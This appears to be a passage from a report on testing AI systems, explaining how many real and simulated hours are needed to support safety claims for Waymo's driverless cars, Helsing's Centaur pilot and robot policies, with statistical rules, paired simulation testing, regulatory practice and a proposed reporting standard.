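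A system can make mistakes that a beginner would avoid and still be better than experts overall. For example, suppose a diagnostic system is wrong in 1% of ordinary cases, while doctors are wrong in 5%. Suppose also that one case in a thousand is of an unusual kind that doctors always get right and the system gets wrong half the time. The system then makes about 1.05 errors per hundred patients and the doctors make about 5, so patients would be foolish to reject the system because its rare errors look stupid. The doctors would come out ahead only if each of those rare errors were more than about 80 times as harmful as an ordinary one.

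Waymo's record is similarly mixed. Its cars have driven past cones that a learner would have noticed, but they have also had about a twentieth as many serious crashes as average drivers. Someone deciding whether to allow them in a city should give most weight to the crashes, but should also consider the cones when deciding whether to let them onto a freeway with workers on it.

People who stress the odd failures of machines often compare machines with a person who never makes mistakes. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation", and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Real people also fail in odd ways. On *FlowBench*, they answered 84% of questions correctly when the movement of objects left the answer unchanged, but only 68.5% when it changed the answer. When movement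 changed which object was closer to the viewer, they were right 54% of the time, and every wrong answer was the one that had been correct before the movement.

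## How much real-world evidence a claim needs

Waymo supports its safety claims with 271 million driverless miles, while Centaur's public record in a real aircraft is three flights. How much real-world experience a developer needs depends mainly on the rarity of the failures it wants to rule out.

### Training hours and test hours

A developer should not count the same hour as both training and testing. The policy keeps changing during training, so an early hour without failures is evidence only about an earlier version. A policy can also memorise the cases it trains on. A fair test uses a frozen policy and cases that were not used in its training.

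Lingemann's million hours were training hours, so they help explain how Centaur learned to fly but don't measure how well it flies. Helsing could measure its skill in the simulator by running the finished version through 10,000 new simulated fights.

Real driving hours call for the same care, because each Waymo drive is a fair test of the software version that drove it but not of a later version that trained on the recording.

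### What a clean record proves

Suppose a frozen system has the same probability p of failing in every hour, and that the hours are independent, so a failure in one makes a failure in another no more likely. The chance of getting through n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty stroke of luck:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

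p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a limit and not an estimate, so the true failure rate may be far lower.

If Centaur's three flights each lasted an hour and nothing failed, the rule excludes only rates above about one failure per hour. The approximation is rough for so few hours, but treating the flights as three separate trials gives a similar result. Software that failed on 63% of its flights would still have a 5% chance of completing three without a failure (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

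Suppose a developer wants to show that its software fails less than once in 100,000 hours. It needs about 300,000 hours without a failure, which is 60 careers of 5,000 hours. A hundred aircraft that each flew 300 hours a year would take ten years to accumulate that many. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours, because the upper limit on the failure rate after one failure in n hours is 4.74/n.

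By the same arithmetic, a million simulated test hours without a failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at three per million hours, but only for failures in the simulator. This limit also requires the hours to be independent. Engineers learn little more from a thousand repeats of nearly the same fight than from one, and three real flights over the same sea within a week are not fully independent either.

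### RAND's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applies this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Even a driverless fleet that never killed anyone would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that.

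A fleet that sometimes fails needs many more miles. The table gives their results for three human benchmarks.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, after a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The size of the rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
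| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

To estimate a death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, researchers need to observe about 96 deaths ((1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96). At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

Google's driverless car project, which later became Waymo, then had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

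Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026 alone, which would have taken the imaginary fleet of 100 cars more than two years. The evidence on serious injuries is now strong. Waymo had about three serious crashes in 271 million miles, so the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of its human benchmark of 0.21.

Waymo's total is also very close to 275 million miles, RAND's lowest figure for deaths, but that distance would be enough only if the fleet had no deaths. Waymo currently reports fatal crashes together with serious injuries.

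A separate comparison of deaths may take fewer than 11 billion miles, because that figure assumes a car only 20% safer than people. If Waymo's death rate were 80% below the national one, similar to its reduction in injury crashes, about 580 million miles would give it an 87% chance of showing that its rate was lower. At its recent pace, Waymo would reach that total around the end of 2027. The number of miles needed could be higher or lower, because the national death rate includes deaths on rural roads and freeways.

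Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are encouraging, but nobody can check them by repeating a fatal crash on a real road.

Kalra and Paddock were right that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe before releasing them. Most of Waymo's safety evidence comes from a service that was already carrying passengers.

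### When the software or the place changes

The rule of three assumes that the same system meets the same conditions throughout, but Waymo keeps updating its software and adding cities. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats this as a problem for insurers, who have to set a price before a new service has any record. Insurers often combine local and general evidence using a credibility weight Z between 0 and 1. In simplified form:

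estimate for a city = Z × the city's own record + (1 − Z) × the average across cities

The weight given to a city's own data rises as more data are collected there. Jang calculated this weight for four metropolitan areas in which Waymo had driven 116 million miles, and got values from 0.12 to 0.46. Even in the area with the highest weight, more than half of the estimate came from elsewhere.

Jang points out that human drivers as a group change slowly, whereas each software release can change a robotaxi's risk at once. Evidence from one city also may not apply to another, because software trained mostly on Phoenix streets might do worse at San Francisco's denser intersections. Distance is a poor guide to how similar two places are, since downtown Phoenix has more in common with downtown Austin than with Phoenix's suburbs.

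Waymo's figures for Atlanta show that a new city provides little evidence by itself. Its cars had no serious-injury crashes there in 8.6 million miles. Average human drivers would have had about two over that distance, but about 15% of the time they would have had none by chance. The case that Waymo prevents serious injuries in Atlanta therefore still rests mostly on its record elsewhere.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because the totals for each version would be too small for firm conclusions. This is a sensible way to find out whether the service as a whole has made roads safer, but it can hide a fault in the newest version. For example, a release in August 2025 made Waymo's cars misjudge stopped school buses, and the miles driven before that release could not have revealed the fault.

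A software release could build up its own safety record, at least for the more common kinds of harm. At about 4 million miles a week, a release running on Waymo's whole fleet would need three to four weeks without a serious-injury crash to show that it has a lower rate of such crashes than average human drivers. To show the same for deaths, it would need more than a year without one, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then.

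### How paired tests turn simulation into evidence

Developers can get more out of a limited number of real tests by pairing them with simulated ones:

1. They freeze the policy and test it in n real cases, chosen at random from the conditions of interest.
2. They rebuild each of those cases in the simulator and run the same policy there.
3. They compare the two results for each case, which shows how far the simulator is off on average and how well it predicts individual results.
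4. They run many more cases in the simulator alone and correct the average.

The simplest correction is:

corrected estimate = simulated average over the extra cases + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

Suppose a robot succeeds in 70% of 100 real tests and in 80% of the same tests in simulation, so the simulated success rate is 10 percentage points too high. In 10,000 further simulated cases, the robot succeeds 76% of the time. The corrected estimate of its real success rate is 76% − 10% = 66%. This is lower than the 70% from the real tests because those 100 cases were a little easier than usual, as their higher success rate in simulation shows.

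This removes the simulator's bias on average, which extra simulated hours alone can never do. Luck in the choice of real tests still leaves some uncertainty. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, calculate it for a version of the method that relies on the simulator less when its predictions are poor:

variance of the estimate = (σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(n + k))

Here σ² is the variance of a single real result, k is the number of extra simulated cases, and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results across the pairs. As k grows, k/(n + k) approaches 1 and the variance falls toward σ²(1 − ρ²)/n, which is the variance that n/(1 − ρ²) real tests would give without a simulator.

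| Correlation between paired results (ρ) | What 100 real tests are worth with unlimited simulation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |
| 0.99 | 5,025 |

If a developer runs no real tests, n is zero, so the effective number of real tests, n/(1 − ρ²), is also zero, however many simulations the developer runs. Nobody can measure the simulator's bias or its correlation with reality (ρ) without paired simulated and real results.

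Luo and colleagues, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, tried the method on real cars at intersections. They used 138 real episodes, a simulated copy of each and 781 further simulated episodes to estimate how close the car came to other vehicles on average. The correlation between the real and simulated results was 0.995. Without the simulator, they would have needed 807 real episodes for the same precision, almost six times as many. Even a perfect simulator would have raised that number only to 919, the total of the real and further simulated episodes, because a simulated episode can't add more precision than a real one.

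The method barely helped with a four-legged walking robot, whose simulated and real errors had a correlation of only 0.07. The researchers then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a program that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the robot's target speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but cut the variance by only about 6%, partly because those 50 pairs could no longer be used in the estimate.

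Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested robot arms that pick up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% when the correlation was 0.72, and by over 20% when it was 0.59. The formula predicts larger reductions, of about 52% and 35%. The difference is probably because their method gives a firm guarantee even for small samples and always applies the full correction. In a third experiment, the correlation was −0.05 and simulation saved no real trials. In the experiment with a correlation of 0.59, they tried up to 50,000 extra simulations, but their best methods had stopped improving by 5,000.

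The correlation in the formula has to come from individual cases. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a Google world model whose results correlated at 0.86 with real results for one robot policy. That figure can't go into the formula because it compares average results under different kinds of unfamiliar conditions. The world model also underestimated how often the robots succeeded. A correlation doesn't reveal a constant error like this, so a simulator can rank conditions well and still give the wrong success rate.

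A developer can also make a simulator look accurate by testing it too little. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) counts a simulator as consistent with reality in a given set of conditions if the 95% interval for the difference between the average simulated and real scores includes zero. It uses 20 simulated and 20 real trials for each comparison. With pass-or-fail results near 50%, that interval extends about 30 percentage points either way, so a simulator that was wrong by 20 points would usually count as consistent. The size of the difference and the width of the interval are more informative than whether the simulator met this standard, and Waabi's 99.7% realism score would be more informative with the same details.

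The most realistic simulator may not be the best one for testing. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) ask whether domain randomisation, which helps robots learn, could also help engineers test them. Their method keeps a collection of varied simulators and relies most on those that have predicted real results well. It then gives more weight to real tests whose results the simulators could predict with confidence. An inaccurate simulator can therefore still help if it is informative. The final estimate is still an average of real results, so the method also needs real tests.

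### Why rare failures are harder

Paired testing works well for results that vary from test to test, such as distances or success rates. Suppose instead that a system fails once in 100,000 hours and its developer has 1,000 paired hours. There is a 99% chance that the real hours contain no failures, in which case the correlation between real and simulated results can't be calculated. If the simulated copies are also free of failures, the measured bias is zero, and the corrected estimate is just the simulator's own failure rate.

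Even if a known correlation of 0.9 gave the fivefold gain for rare failures, the claim would still need about 57,000 hours instead of 300,000. Luo and colleagues warn that their method measures average performance and may miss dangers that averages hide.

Simulators also tend to be least accurate about extreme behaviour. Many traffic simulators use a bell curve to describe how far drivers depart from their expected acceleration. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared that curve with recorded driving from the United States, Europe and China. Departures of more than five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common as the bell curve predicted. A curve whose tails fall off much more slowly predicted their frequency well and gave realistic crash rates in simulation.

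*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) uses crash statistics to correct the simulated traffic. It gives each type of human error a probability, then adjusts these probabilities until each type of crash happens about as often in the simulator as on real roads. This should make dangerous situations appear at a realistic rate, but a developer still has to check that the car under test responds to them as it would on the road.

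Simulation is better at finding failures than at ruling them out, because engineers can test a simulated failure on the real machine but don't know what to test when they find none. Google's researchers found unsafe robot behaviour in their world model and then reproduced it on the real robot. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) reports 28 disturbances that looked harmless in simulation but made a physical robot leave its permitted area. The simulator had missed about a third of the disturbances that caused real failures.

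### What regulators accept

Aviation regulators have the longest experience with simulated evidence, and they use a form of paired testing. Before pilots in the United States can train for credit in a full-flight simulator, its operator must show that the simulator reproduces data recorded from the real aircraft within set tolerances. The FAA then inspects the simulator regularly. This procedure is designed for simulators that train people, so passing it does not show that a simulator is good enough for certifying an AI pilot.

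Regulators require that any system failure that would destroy an airliner occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, which is not feasible. Regulators therefore also examine the design, the backup systems and how engineers developed and checked the software. This examination is harder for a neural network such as Centaur's, because engineers can't trace each of its decisions to a written requirement. Military authorities certify fighters under their own rules.

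Rules for driverless cars differ between Europe and the United States. A 2022 European Union regulation allows manufacturers to use simulation as part of the evidence for a fully automated vehicle if they show that their simulation tools are credible. The US federal government doesn't approve cars before sale. Instead, manufacturers certify that their cars meet the safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order recalls afterwards. Axios reports that regulators may eventually use simulated driving tests to decide whether a car is safe to deploy. Urtasun, whose company would benefit from such tests, told Axios that developers should first have to prove that their simulators are realistic.

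The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts computer modelling as supporting evidence for medical devices. In its 2023 guidance, it asks for stronger validation when a decision depends heavily on the model and when a mistake could do serious harm. The guidance covers models built on physics or physiology, such as a simulation of blood flow, and not purely data-driven ones, so it offers no ready-made test for a language model that plays a patient. The FDA also lets makers of AI devices seek advance approval for a plan listing future software changes and the tests for each. This addresses the problem of updates, at least for changes makers can foresee.

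### Gathering real hours in stages

If some real-world evidence has to come from use, developers can limit the risk by deploying a system in stages. The system first works under supervision in easy conditions, and its developer extends its use as its record grows. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, along with regulations that authorities revise as the evidence comes in.

The rule of three gives a rough guide to how fast the stages can grow. After n hours without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/n per hour, so another n hours at that rate would produce about three failures. If each stage is as long as all the earlier ones combined and the true rate is below the limit, the expected number of failures in the next stage is about three or fewer. A system that started with 100 hours without a failure would pass 300,000 hours after 12 doublings.

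Three failures are too many if each could kill someone, so the early stages need a person who can step in. If a safety pilot catches 99% of failures, the expected number of uncaught ones falls from 3 to 0.03. Centaur flew with a safety pilot, and a physician watched each of AMIE's conversations for the same reason. Developers should still count each rescue as a failure of the software. Otherwise the record mostly reflects how well the software and its supervisor work together.

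Waymo requires each new version to pass simulation tests and then a safety review before release. It also prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to deploy. Waymo says it uses crash data from public roads to check whether this process works. This is a good partial answer to the problem of updates, because if many versions pass the review and then drive safely, there is some reason to trust the next one that passes. But the August 2025 release with the school-bus fault also reached public roads, so passing the review does not guarantee that a version has no serious faults.

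Delaying release can also cause harm. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument depends on the cars being safer when they are released, which the supervised stages have to establish separately for each kind of road. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving in effect sent the company back a stage on freeways, while its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

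### A short reporting standard

Developers who advertise their systems' training hours could give readers most of what they need in half a page. *STREAM (ChemBio)* already asks developers who report tests of dangerous AI capabilities to name the exact model version, state the uncertainty in the results, and explain what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong. A similar standard for claims about experience would cover six things:

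- Hours: simulated training hours, simulated test hours and real hours, each given separately, with the rule for counting them.
- Simulator validation: the number of paired tests, the average difference between simulated and real results, and their correlation.
- Conditions: the tasks, places, weather and opponents in the tests, and any important ones that the tests left out.
- Human baseline: who the people were, how many took part, and what information and equipment they had, as the checklist from Wei, Paskov and colleagues requires.
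- Failures: what counts as one, how many occurred, how often a supervisor stepped in, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.
- Software version: which version produced each result, and what has changed since.

Rewritten to this standard, the claim that Centaur gained a million hours of experience in 72 hours would read roughly as follows:

Centaur can train for one million simulated hours in 72 hours of computing, but it is undisclosed how those hours are counted and how many simulated hours were used only for testing. It has controlled a real Gripen E on three flights, in May and June 2025, for an undisclosed total time. The flights covered combat beyond visual range over the Baltic Sea, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot aboard, and one was against a real aircraft. No paired tests of the simulator against real flights have been disclosed, nor has Centaur's performance against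 real jamming or live missiles. Against human pilots, Centaur won about half its fights in May 2025, and it beat two former military pilots several times in a simulator in September 2026. The number of fights and the information and controls each side had are undisclosed. Nothing has been disclosed about how a failure was defined, how many failures there were, how often the safety pilot took over, or which software version produced each result.

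Helsing and Saab have good reason to keep some of this secret, since an enemy could use a list of Centaur's failures. For such cases, STREAM proposes giving the sensitive details to an independent body and publishing that body's statement about them. A military test centre could be that body for Centaur.

The companies could also begin validating the simulator without another flight. If Helsing still has the recordings and the software version from the three flights, it could rerun each engagement in the simulator and publish how closely the results match the recordings.
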